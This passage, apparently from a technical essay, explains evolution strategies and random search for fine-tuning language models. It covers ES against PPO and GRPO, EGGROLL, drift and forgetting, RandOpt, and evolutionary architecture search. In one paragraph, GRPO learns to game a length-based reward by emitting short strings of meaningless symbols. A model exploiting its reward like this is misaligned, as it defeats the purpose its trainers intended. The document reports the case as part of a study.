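3. Give every offspring the same tasks and record its score Rᵢ.
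4. Convert each score to a z-score Zᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the offspring's average.
5. Discard the offspring and move the parent along the score-weighted average of the mutations:

w → w + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here α is the learning rate. The formula moves the parent towards the mutations of offspring with above-average scores and away from the mutations of those with below-average scores. The parent's own score doesn't appear in the formula. The computer doesn't need to store the lists, because a random number generator can recreate each one from a short starting number called a seed.

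The earliest evolution strategy, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. Daan Wierstra and colleagues later replaced this choice with a weighted sum over all the offspring. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues used a simplified version to train deep networks for Atari games and control tasks. It performed about as well as reinforcement learning, the standard method for such problems, but needed more trials.

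Later accounts disagree about how large their populations were. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports a maximum of 1,440. The networks in this line of research had at most a few million weights, and most researchers expected larger networks to need far larger populations.

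### Fine-tuning with thirty offspring

Qiu and colleagues mutated all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 offspring per round. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

They compared ES with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. In both, the model writes answers to a question and a gradient step makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. GRPO scores each answer relative to a group of other answers to the same question. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems solved. For GRPO, it shows the better result from two group sizes.

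| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

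All the methods had the same number of scored attempts. The team tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used a single set for ES, which should have favoured reinforcement learning.

ES had a smaller advantage in other experiments. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model with four billion weights, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 rounds, ES beat GRPO on all four, but only by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. After 100 rounds, ES was level with GRPO on Countdown and 6.8 points behind on chemistry.

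These results are consistent with the calculation in favour of gradients, because reinforcement learning doesn't have the exact gradient either. The score arrives only after the model has chosen its words, and the gradient can't be computed through those choices, so reinforcement learning has to estimate it from random samples. It makes a random choice at every word but receives one score for the whole answer, so it is hard to work out which words earned the score. ES changes the weights at random once for each offspring, which then answers without further randomness. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this gives ES a steadier signal on tasks with long answers, but say direct evidence for this explanation is still missing.

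They also fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers, scoring each answer only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct one. GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept it close to the original model. ES didn't do this in any of its runs, even without the penalty. They attribute this to ES rewarding a whole neighbourhood of weights, so that a trick that works at only one point in it scores badly on average. But this comparison covered one task, with four runs per setting, and ES would still reward a trick that worked across the neighbourhood.

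The two methods may also produce models that differ in the range of problems they can solve. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured how often at least one of k answers to a mathematics problem was correct. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in half the set and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance on every problem. With one attempt per problem, the first solves 45% of the problems on average and the second solves 30%. With ten attempts, the first solves 50% and the second solves 97%.

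In tests on school mathematics with models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, ES typically matched reinforcement learning when models had two attempts at a problem and did better when they had more. With many attempts, some models did worse after reinforcement learning than before it, which didn't happen with ES. The advantage persisted in models of up to 32 billion weights, but for the larger models Hayes and colleagues used reinforcement-learned versions published by other groups, so differences in training may have contributed. Some of the same researchers also reported the Countdown results.

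### Populations of a million

Testing a large population of offspring is slow when each has its own full set of weights, because graphics processors are most efficient when they apply the same weights to many inputs at once.

Sarkar and colleagues address this with EGGROLL, a version of ES that uses simpler mutations. Suppose the weights of one layer form a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. An ordinary mutation needs about 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can draw one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and change each weight in proportion to the product of the numbers drawn for its row and column. Mathematicians call a table built this way rank 1. All the offspring can share the main calculation with the parent's weights, and each then adds a correction that takes little computation. For billion-weight models with large populations, this made training about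 a hundred times faster.

A single rank-1 mutation can change a layer only in a very restricted pattern, but the average of thousands of them can move the parent in any direction. EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven of 16 game and control tasks, about equally well on seven and worse on two.

For fine-tuning, the team mostly used RWKV-7, a family of language models whose working memory stays the same size however long the text is, which leaves room on the processor for more offspring. EGGROLL scored 35% on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, while GRPO scored 23% in the same time on the same hardware. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which have a more conventional design, so EGGROLL's advantage seems to depend partly on how well the model suits the hardware.

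The largest model had 14 billion weights. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 7% to 33%. The training method GRPO didn't fit in memory, so it has no result for comparison.

### Training from scratch

All of these language models had already learned from text by gradient descent, a stage called pretraining. There is much less evidence that ES can replace gradient descent in that stage.

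Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model entirely with EGGROLL. The model's weights were integers from a narrow range, which rules out ordinary gradient descent. It had six layers of width 256, which amounts to only a few million weights. It learned to predict text one character at a time, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576.

The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional network of the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent with the same amount of data per step. But ES needed about 180 times as much processor time. The conventional network was also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas engineers usually use Adam or a similar method. The result shows that mutation can pretrain a small model, which may make sense when data is scarcer than computing power. It remains unclear whether the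 method could train a large model with a practical amount of computation.

Population size mattered much more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. A population of two did far worse than larger ones on the same data. In pretraining, every character in the text has a known right answer, and backpropagation turns each error into a slope for every weight. ES reduces the same information to one score per offspring. When fine-tuning uses only a single final score, there is much less information to lose.

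### When every offspring is worse than the parent

Dailey and colleagues found that evolution strategies can improve the parent without any offspring that beat it, which most evolutionary searches depend on finding. In their 500-round Sudoku and Countdown runs with Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct, each round had 30 offspring, with σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, and every offspring attempted the same 800 puzzles. Many offspring beat the parent at first. Partway through training almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. They call this the evolution strategies paradox.

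The same thing happened with another language model and with a 60,000-weight network that learned to recognize handwritten digits from a random start, so it doesn't require pretraining. The effect is weaker when each round uses fewer puzzles, because the scores are noisier.

The taxi-fare model shows how this can happen. With w₂ at its best value of 3, a parent at w₁ = 1.9, slightly below the optimum of 2, has a loss of 0.047. Two offspring at 1.4 and 2.4 do much worse, with losses of 1.68 and 0.75, but the lower loss at 2.4 indicates that w₁ should rise. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the ES formula uses the difference between the two losses to take a much shorter step in that direction, which moves the parent to 1.95 and reduces its loss to 0.012.

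In a network with billions of weights, the offspring are worse because of curvature. Random mutations with the same σ have almost the same length, typically differing by about one part in 100,000, so if the curvature is spread over many directions, every offspring loses about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between offspring.

Those differences still carry information about the slope. Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 mutations at sizes from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002. Mutations that did relatively well at a large size also tended to do relatively well at a small size, even when every large mutation was worse than the parent. The correlation was weaker between sizes that were further apart, but it was positive in most comparisons.

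Averaging then makes the step much less harmful than the mutations behind it. As in Fisher's model, each random step splits into a useful part, here of length uᵢ up the slope, and a sideways part. On an even slope with exact scores, the z-score Zᵢ equals uᵢ. In the weighted average, the useful parts therefore become uᵢ², which is never negative, and together they move the parent a distance α up the slope. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. With d weights, what remains of them has length

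α × √((d − 1)/N)

With seven billion weights and 30 offspring, each unit of movement up the slope comes with √(7 × 10⁹/30) ≈ 15,000 units of irrelevant sideways movement. This estimate assumes ideal conditions. Noisy scores and curvature reduce the uphill movement but not the sideways movement, so the real ratio is probably higher.

The parent can still improve because its step is short. With these settings, a mutation is about 84 long and the ES step about 7.6. The reduction in fitness from curvature grows with the square of the length, so it is only about 1/120 as large for the parent as for a typical offspring. The parent improves as long as the gain from the slope exceeds this reduction.

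### Why not use smaller mutations or the best offspring?

Dailey and colleagues tried smaller mutations on Sudoku, with σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025. More offspring beat the parent, but training made much less progress. A tiny change to the weights can flip a few answers from right to wrong or back, so the score is jagged at fine scales. The score differences that small mutations produce are hard to distinguish from this jaggedness. Very large mutations move the weights so far that the offspring's scores no longer reflect the slope near the parent.

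Their model of the landscape gives a best mutation size between these extremes. At that size, if the slope accounts for little of the variation in scores, the average offspring scores below the parent by about half the square root of the effective rank, measured in standard deviations of the scores. For an effective rank of 100, that is five standard deviations, so almost no offspring would beat the parent even at the best mutation size.

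The team also tested whether following only the best offspring would be enough. In each round they picked the best of 30 mutations and shrank it to the length of a normal ES step. The parent improved over 500 rounds, but clearly less than with the weighted average, as the theory predicts. On an even slope, the best of 30 mutations typically lies 2.04 units up the slope. After shrinking, it moves the parent about 0.37α in that direction, compared with α for the weighted average, which also uses the information in the other 29 offspring.

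Adding offspring eventually stops helping. At several stages of the Sudoku run, the team generated 30 separate ES steps for each of several population sizes. The improvement per step rose with population size and levelled off at about 30 offspring. The steps kept getting shorter beyond that point, but reducing the sideways movement gains nothing once it is too small to do noticeable harm.

That harm is small if most directions in weight space are nearly flat. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports that adjusting a small number of combinations of weights can be as effective as adjusting all of them. In 2026 Qiyao Liang and colleagues proposed a "blessing of dimensionality" for fine-tuning. According to *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), they argue that a few kinds of change account for most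 of the improvement in score, but that many directions in weight space contain some of that change. A random mutation is therefore likely to contain a little of it.

"A few" can mean dozens or more. If offspring typically score five standard deviations below the parent, the formulas for curvature give an effective rank of at least 50. That is a tiny fraction of seven billion, but it is enough to put nearly every offspring below the parent.

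### Is this still selection?

There is a strong case for calling ES slope estimation, because no offspring survives or is copied, and the worst ones influence the next parent as much as the best. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, as the number of weights d grows, the average ES step approaches the gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the Sudoku run used a σ of 0.001, about 84 times larger. But the theorem assumes that the overall size of the weights stays fixed as networks grow, so it doesn't establish whether 0.001 is too large for this model.

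With larger mutations, ES follows the slope of the average score in the parent's neighbourhood. This equals the slope at the parent if the curvature is the same everywhere. When the curvature varies, ES tends to move towards flatter regions, as populations with high mutation rates do, so it may end up with different weights from gradient descent.

The Price equation gives some support to the opposite reading. The weighted average in the ES formula is the covariance between the offspring's scores and their mutations, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The equation's selection term is also a covariance between success and traits. Suppose each offspring left 1 + Zᵢ/2 copies, so that one standard deviation above the average meant 1.5 copies and one below meant 0.5. With the Sudoku settings, selection would shift the population's average weights by exactly the ES step. (The rule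 fails for an offspring more than two standard deviations below the average, which can't leave a negative number of copies.)

But a population's average is not one of its members. If the Sudoku offspring copied themselves, the next generation would all be worse than the original parent. ES instead uses the differences between the offspring to build a new network, which can be better than all of them. The closest biological equivalent is recombination among many parents, although it mixes genes that individuals already carry and doesn't push the next generation away from the worst individuals.

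Dailey and colleagues reject both descriptions and call the method a new paradigm. They argue that 30 offspring are far too few to estimate a slope in billions of dimensions, and that finding good offspring can't be the explanation when there are none. The ES step is indeed nearly perpendicular to the slope, at an angle of about 89.996 degrees. But their own equations divide the step into movement along the slope and random noise that averages to zero. The step is therefore a very noisy estimate of the slope, and it works because the noise does little damage.

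If selection means keeping or copying the better variants, these experiments show that mutation can train a network with billions of weights when a method other than selection uses the results. They are poor evidence that a search that only keeps improved offspring would do as well. Such a search would have kept almost no offspring in the later part of the Sudoku run.

### Drift and forgetting

The sideways movement may not affect the training score, but it accumulates. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their four tasks in turn and measured how far its weights moved. After the first task, the distance was 87 with ES and 1.0 with GRPO. After all four, it was 173 with ES and 1.84 with GRPO.

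Nearly all of the ES movement was a random walk. If no direction affected the score, the expected squared distance after T rounds would be

α²Td/N

With α = 0.00075, 30 offspring and four billion weights, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, almost exactly what they measured. Biologists would call this neutral drift. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found a smaller gap in four models, though ES still moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. They too suggest that part of this distance comes from movement with little effect on the score.

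Although the ES and GRPO solutions are far apart, Hoy and colleagues found no sharp drop in accuracy on the four tasks when they tested networks at points along the straight line between them. The two methods had moved in almost perpendicular directions and reached equally good solutions on the same plateau.

Changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the training score may still affect something else. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that ES improved performance on new tasks but caused significant loss of earlier abilities. GRPO caused much less forgetting. Abdi and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the ES changes and the number of weights they affect.

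Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results. Training on all four tasks changed accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on an instruction-following test rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

The number of rounds per task also mattered. With 300, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply as training continued. Hoy and colleagues describe 100 as comparatively stable, but ES still lost accuracy in some of their results. Over three runs, its average accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% after the last task, while GRPO's rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with a Llama model, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

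Fewer rounds or larger populations should reduce the drift. By the random-walk formula, a hundred times as many offspring would cut the distance tenfold. Each round would also take a hundred times as much compute, unless a method such as EGGROLL reduced the compute needed per offspring.

Another remedy for forgetting is to keep testing the old skills during training. Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, used ES to train networks on a series of simulated walking and running tasks. Without precautions, the networks severely forgot earlier tasks. Including earlier tasks in later training greatly reduced the forgetting and sometimes helped with new tasks. But the networks learned new tasks less readily as more of the training went to old ones.

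## Why do some random changes improve large pretrained models?

Random changes usually harm a working system, but large language models seem to be an exception. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola report that adding random noise to every weight of a large pretrained model often leaves it at least as good at a given task as before. In the largest model they tested, more than half of the changes did so.

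### Counting the helpful changes

Gan and Isola define solution density as the chance that a random change raises a model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m]

Here s(w) is the score with weights w, and ε is a list of independent random numbers, one per weight, with a typical size of 0.005. That is five times as large as the mutations in Dailey and colleagues' ES runs. With a margin of zero, a copy that only ties with the original counts as a success.

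Researchers made 500 mutated copies of Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 0% of the copies of the model with half a billion weights matched or beat the original, compared with 64% for the model with 32 billion. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The share that gained at least five percentage points also rose with model size.

If every weight mattered equally, Fisher's model would predict the opposite. The largest model has 64 times as many weights as the smallest, and each weight gets the same amount of noise. At the same distance from the optimum, x would be 64 times larger and almost no change would help. So either most of the extra weights add directions in which the score is nearly flat, or the optimum for the task is much further away. The 0% for the smallest model applies only to this size of mutation, and smaller mutations would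 do less damage.

The 64% figure is higher than the half expected on a smooth slope. Ties account for some of the excess. The landscape may also curve upwards around the model, and Gan and Isola describe the larger models as sitting in a "valley" of accuracy. The original model has only one score, which may also have been low by chance. If it was 0.36 standard deviations below the average of the copies, 64% of them would beat it even if the noise made no difference on average.

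The helpful changes were mostly specialized, and those that helped most on one task tended to harm performance on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 mutated copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They measured specialization as one minus the average correlation between the rankings, so it is 0 if the rankings are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. Specialization rose with model size.

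Unrelated rankings are enough to produce this pattern. If a change independently has a 50% chance of helping each of seven tasks, only about one change in 128 will help all seven. Noisy scores also make rankings look less related than they are, so part of the specialization may be measurement error.

In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves such as waves, steps and straight lines. They then made 1,000 mutated copies of it and looked for ones that were good at continuing one particular straight line. When the network had trained on many kinds of curve, some of the copies were good at this. An untrained network produced no good copies, because small changes to its weights hardly affected its output. Mutation didn't improve a network that had trained only on straight lines, because it already continued them almost perfectly.

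### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of a model and add noise of size 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 best.
4. Put each new question to all 50 and return the most common answer.

RandOpt has variation and selection but no accumulation, because no copy becomes the parent of another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RandOpt, reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO) and ES, all with the same training compute. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and the chemistry task is to classify reactions.

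| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
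| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion, chemistry | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it uses 50 answers to each question, whereas the trained models gave one. With voting over 50 answers, PPO, GRPO and ES each reached about 79% on Countdown using the OLMo model. The reinforcement learning runs may also have been weak, since Qiu and colleagues got much higher Countdown scores from PPO and GRPO with the same Llama model.

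Much of the improvement came from the format of the answers. A strict checker marks a correct number wrong if it does not appear after the required symbol. On 1,319 GSM8K questions, RandOpt raised the three-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy to 86.7%. Correcting the format added 19.0 percentage points, about three fifths of the gain. Solving problems that the original model had got wrong added 12.3 points, and new errors on questions it had got right took away 0.7. Gan and Isola found that a large part of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

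### The same gain from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and examined how much of the model needs noise to achieve them. Adding noise to all the weights of the OLMo model raised its accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. A language model passes its input through a stack of similar blocks, and adding noise to a single part of the first block recovered at least 85% of that gain.

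Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged. At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and normally picks the one with the highest score. To make a variant of the model, they added a random number to each token's score, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. For example, one variant's numbers might slightly raise the score of "so" relative to "therefore". They made many such variants, selected the best on 200 questions and combined their answers by vote, as in RandOpt.

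The table gives the results for MATH-500 with the OLMo model. The second set of results uses Gan and Isola's own code, which allows shorter answers.

| Method | 1,000 variants, longer answers | 5,000 variants, original code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3% | 51.0% |
| Original model, vote over 50 randomly sampled answers | 77.7% | 67.3% |
| Noise in all weights, selection and vote | 74.7% | 70.0% |
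| Noise in the outputs, selection and vote | 81.3% | 72.7% |

Output noise's lead over weight noise is less secure than it looks in the first column. Weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 variants and longer answers, and the 2.7-point difference with the original code was borderline. Across 28 model-task pairs, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each was better on three of the other six.

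Voting can raise accuracy even if no variant is better than the original. Suppose 40% of the variants answer a question correctly, and no single wrong answer is given by more than 10%. A variant picked at random will probably be wrong, but the most common answer among 50 variants will almost always be right. This explains why voting over ordinary random answers did so well on MATH-500.

Gan and Isola had also tested this kind of vote, but on Countdown it raised the OLMo model's score only from 64.8% to 66.8%. Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% with it, slightly more than with weight noise. The results may differ because the two teams allowed different amounts of randomness in the answers. If the higher figure is right, weight noise adds nothing to voting in this case.

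Selection mattered more for weaker models. On Countdown, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 24.9% with a plain vote, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with output noise. But selection can also favour a trick. On the chemistry task, every Qwen model scored exactly 31.9% with either kind of noise, the same score as always naming the most common type of reaction.

Dufour and colleagues found that a method that never changes the weights does about as well as RandOpt. This refutes the inference that RandOpt works because there are task experts hidden near the pretrained weights. It doesn't refute the counts of solution density, because those come from testing single copies of the model without a vote. The experiments also stop at models with seven billion weights, whereas the density was highest at 32 billion.

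Dufour and colleagues argue that weight noise acts mainly by shifting the token scores, much as output noise does. To test this, they predicted those shifts from the slopes alone. With weight noise of size 0.001, the prediction reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token, but this fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Because Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, this explanation fits the voting method better than it fits the density counts.

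### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Choosing the best of many copies makes the winner look better than it is. A score on 200 questions depends partly on which questions happen to suit a copy. If all the copies are equally good and luck moves their scores by a typical 2 points, the top score will still stand well above the average:

| Number of copies | Apparent lead of the best copy over the average |
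|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 5,000 | 7.4 points |

Four times as many questions would halve these leads.

When the copies also differ in real ability, part of the winner's lead is real. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the expected real part is

real lead = apparent lead × V / (V + L)

where V is the variance of real ability and L is the variance of luck. Suppose real ability varies by a typical 1 point and luck by 2, so that V = 1 and L = 4. The best of 1,000 copies will appear about 7.2 points better than average, but only a fifth of that, about 1.4 points, will remain on new questions. Animal breeders use a similar ratio, called heritability, to predict how much of a prize animal's advantage its offspring will inherit.

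Dufour and colleagues saw a loss of this kind with the OLMo model on Countdown. The best mutated copy gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. In a separate test on 200 new questions, the original scored 67.7%, randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4% and selected copies averaged 69.7%. The random changes did no harm on average, but selecting among the copies added only 0.3 points over choosing them at random.

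Luck in the original model's score can also distort the count of helpful changes. When Dufour and colleagues added noise to single tables of weights in the OLMo model's first block, 92% to 98% of the copies beat the original on the selection questions in several cases. A smooth slope could not produce such a high share. The original may have been unlucky on those questions, or it may really perform worse than most models close to it.

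RandOpt's final scores aren't inflated this way, because they come from test questions that weren't used in selection. The problem arises when someone calls a particular copy an expert because of its selection score.

### Abilities the model already has

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose a reason why random search succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. They argue that a pretrained model already has many abilities and that fine-tuning mostly pushes it into a state where it uses one of them.

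To test this, they trained a single list of numbers for each layer and added it to the layer's output. Because the lists were the same for every question, any difference between the answers to two questions had to come from the frozen model. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, adding these lists raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained correction to each table of weights, reached 74.5%.

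A constant push failed when the model lacked what the task required. One such task was to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder after division by three. On two models, the push scored 36% and 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while a large LoRA scored 52% and 55%.

A push can still work when its strength or direction is somewhat off. Gröger and colleagues trained pushes for nine behaviours, such as answering in French, writing in bullet points and copying the input. They then varied each push's strength and turned it away from its trained direction. Typically, at least half of the gain remained at 0.61 to 1.86 times the trained strength, or with a turn of up to 50 degrees. The size of a behaviour's region is the share of tested combinations of strength and direction that kept at least half the gain.

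If a random change helps by landing in such a region, wide regions should be easier to hit. Gröger and colleagues made 300 mutated copies of each model at each of several noise sizes. They scored the copies on 32 items and retested the best 20 on 64 unseen items. They called a copy an expert only if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the unseen items.

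On GSM8K, 20% of the re-tested copies passed on average, but the share varied widely among the 18 models. It was 87% for two of the Qwen models and at most 3% for ten other models. The share did not rise steadily with size, since one of the two Qwen models at 87% had three billion weights, while a Qwen model with 27 billion reached only 12%. A strong model may already score too high to gain 10 points.

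Experts were much rarer for the nine behaviours. The search found an expert for only 12 of the 162 model-behaviour pairs. The share of pairs with an expert rose from 0% in the quarter with the narrowest regions to 3%, 10% and 17% in the next three quarters.

This supports the explanation, but there were only 12 successes, and some may be luck, since a yes-or-no score on 64 items can vary by about 6 points. The behaviours with wide regions were also those the trained push produced most strongly, so width may partly reflect how well a model can do the task at all. The GSM8K experts also didn't closely resemble trained models. A constant push trained on an expert's answers kept only 48% of the experts' improvement, compared with 92% when the answers came from a model with a trained push.

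### An exception or a prediction?

In Dailey and colleagues' ES runs, helpful mutations became rare as the model approached its best performance on the puzzles. A general model starts further from its best on a specific task. Pretraining rewards predicting all kinds of text, while GSM8K rewards putting the right number in the right place, so a model can be close to its best at predicting text and still have room to improve on GSM8K. Likewise, the small network for continuing curves gained from random changes after general training but gained nothing from them after training on the test task alone.

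So a general model that nobody has tuned to a task is not a true exception. But the theory did not predict that helpful changes would become more common in larger models, and Gan and Isola do not settle why they do. The increase would fit the theory if the extra weights mostly added flat directions, but we can't tell that from the density counts alone.

The theory also predicts that nearly all the mutated copies that do better at arithmetic will do worse at predicting the kind of text the model originally learned from. Testing this would help distinguish the two readings. If many of those copies also got better at predicting that text, the rule about harm would have a real exception.

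## Does evolution find better network architectures than random search?

RandOpt never builds on its best candidates, whereas evolution mutates its best candidates and tests the results. Researchers have directly compared random search with evolution for finding network architectures. Evolution usually does better, but how much better depends on how rare good designs are among the candidates.

### How a structure evolves

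Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved networks to classify images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny labelled pictures. They fixed the outer structure in advance as a stack of repeated modules called cells, so the search had to design only two cells, a normal one and one that shrinks the image.

A cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier outputs, applies an operation to each and adds the results. The eight available operations are standard in image recognition and include convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, and pooling, which replaces each patch with its average or maximum. An architecture is defined by two cell designs, so it is a list of 40 choices, 20 of inputs and 20 of operations. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ such lists, although many describe the same network.

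The search works as follows:

1. Build 100 random architectures, train each one briefly and record its accuracy on images held back from training.
2. Draw 25 members of this population at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and change one randomly chosen input or operation. (One copy in 20 stays unchanged.)
4. Train the offspring from scratch and score it.
5. Add the offspring to the population, remove the oldest member and return to step 2.

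Every architecture leaves the population after 100 rounds, regardless of its score. Each has a 22% chance of appearing in any one draw, so even one that was always the best would become a parent only about 22 times.

Real and colleagues removed the oldest member of the population instead of the worst because scores depend partly on luck. Training starts from random weights, so the same architecture can score differently each time. If only the worst networks were removed, one network with a lucky score could keep producing offspring throughout the search. Under the age rule, an architecture lasts only if its copies also train well. The rule tended to help in small experiments, including one on an artificial problem in which noise was the only difficulty.

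### The first controlled comparison

Real and colleagues compared evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which a second network proposes architectures and learns to favour the kinds that score well. They ran each method five times, with 20,000 architectures per run and the same training code. One run used 450 graphics processors for about a week.

Evolution and reinforcement learning finished with similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster early on, and its networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning.

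Real and colleagues then enlarged the best evolved design by hand and trained it on ImageNet, a much harder set of images. It reached 82.8% accuracy. The best human design in their comparison reached 81.5%, and two designs of similar size from other automated searches reached 82.7% and 82.9%. An even larger version of the evolved design set a record of 83.9%. The researchers acknowledged that random search might do as well if it ran for a very long time.

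### Stronger random searches

Random search had often been a weak baseline. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, note that one earlier paper had compared its method with 24 random architectures and another with only one. They gave random search two shortcuts that more complex methods already used. With early stopping, they abandoned weak candidates partway through training, which let them try more than 700 architectures. With weight sharing, they trained one large network containing all the candidates, then scored each candidate using its part of the shared weights.

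The table compares the resulting networks on CIFAR-10. DARTS makes the choice between operations continuous so that it can search by gradient descent.

| Search method | Average error | Search cost in processor-days |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 24 architectures | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random, early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random, shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
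| Evolution (a later design by Real and colleagues) | 2.55% | 3,150 |

Six independent runs of random search with shared weights gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%. That range is wider than the gap between the best of these runs and DARTS. The evolved design has the lowest error, but it came from a different set of possible architectures, and finding it took over 300 times as much compute. Li and Talwalkar's results show that weak baselines had exaggerated the benefit of sophisticated searches. But they did not rerun evolution under their own conditions, so their results don't show how much selection adds when compute is equal.

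A calculation shows why random search is hard to beat. If scores were exact, the best of 700 random architectures would have an even chance of being in the top 0.1% of all possible architectures. Searching further is worthwhile only if architectures within that 0.1% differ noticeably in performance.

### A complete table of designs

In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) listed all 423,000 distinct cells within certain size limits and trained a network built from each one three times on CIFAR-10. This made it possible to check how much accuracy varies between designs. Most of the networks scored above 90%, and the best averaged 94.32%. Cells modelled on two well-known human designs, ResNet and Inception, scored 93.12% and 92.95%.

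Most candidates are decent because experts had already made many of the important decisions. They fixed the outer structure, allowed only operations known to work on images, and tuned the training settings to suit an average cell. Each candidate also trains from scratch, so its weights can adapt to its structure. Replacing a medium-sized convolution with the smallest kind lowered accuracy by only 1.16 percentage points on average, and replacing it with pooling lowered it by 1.99 points. Making either swap in an already trained network would probably lower accuracy far more.

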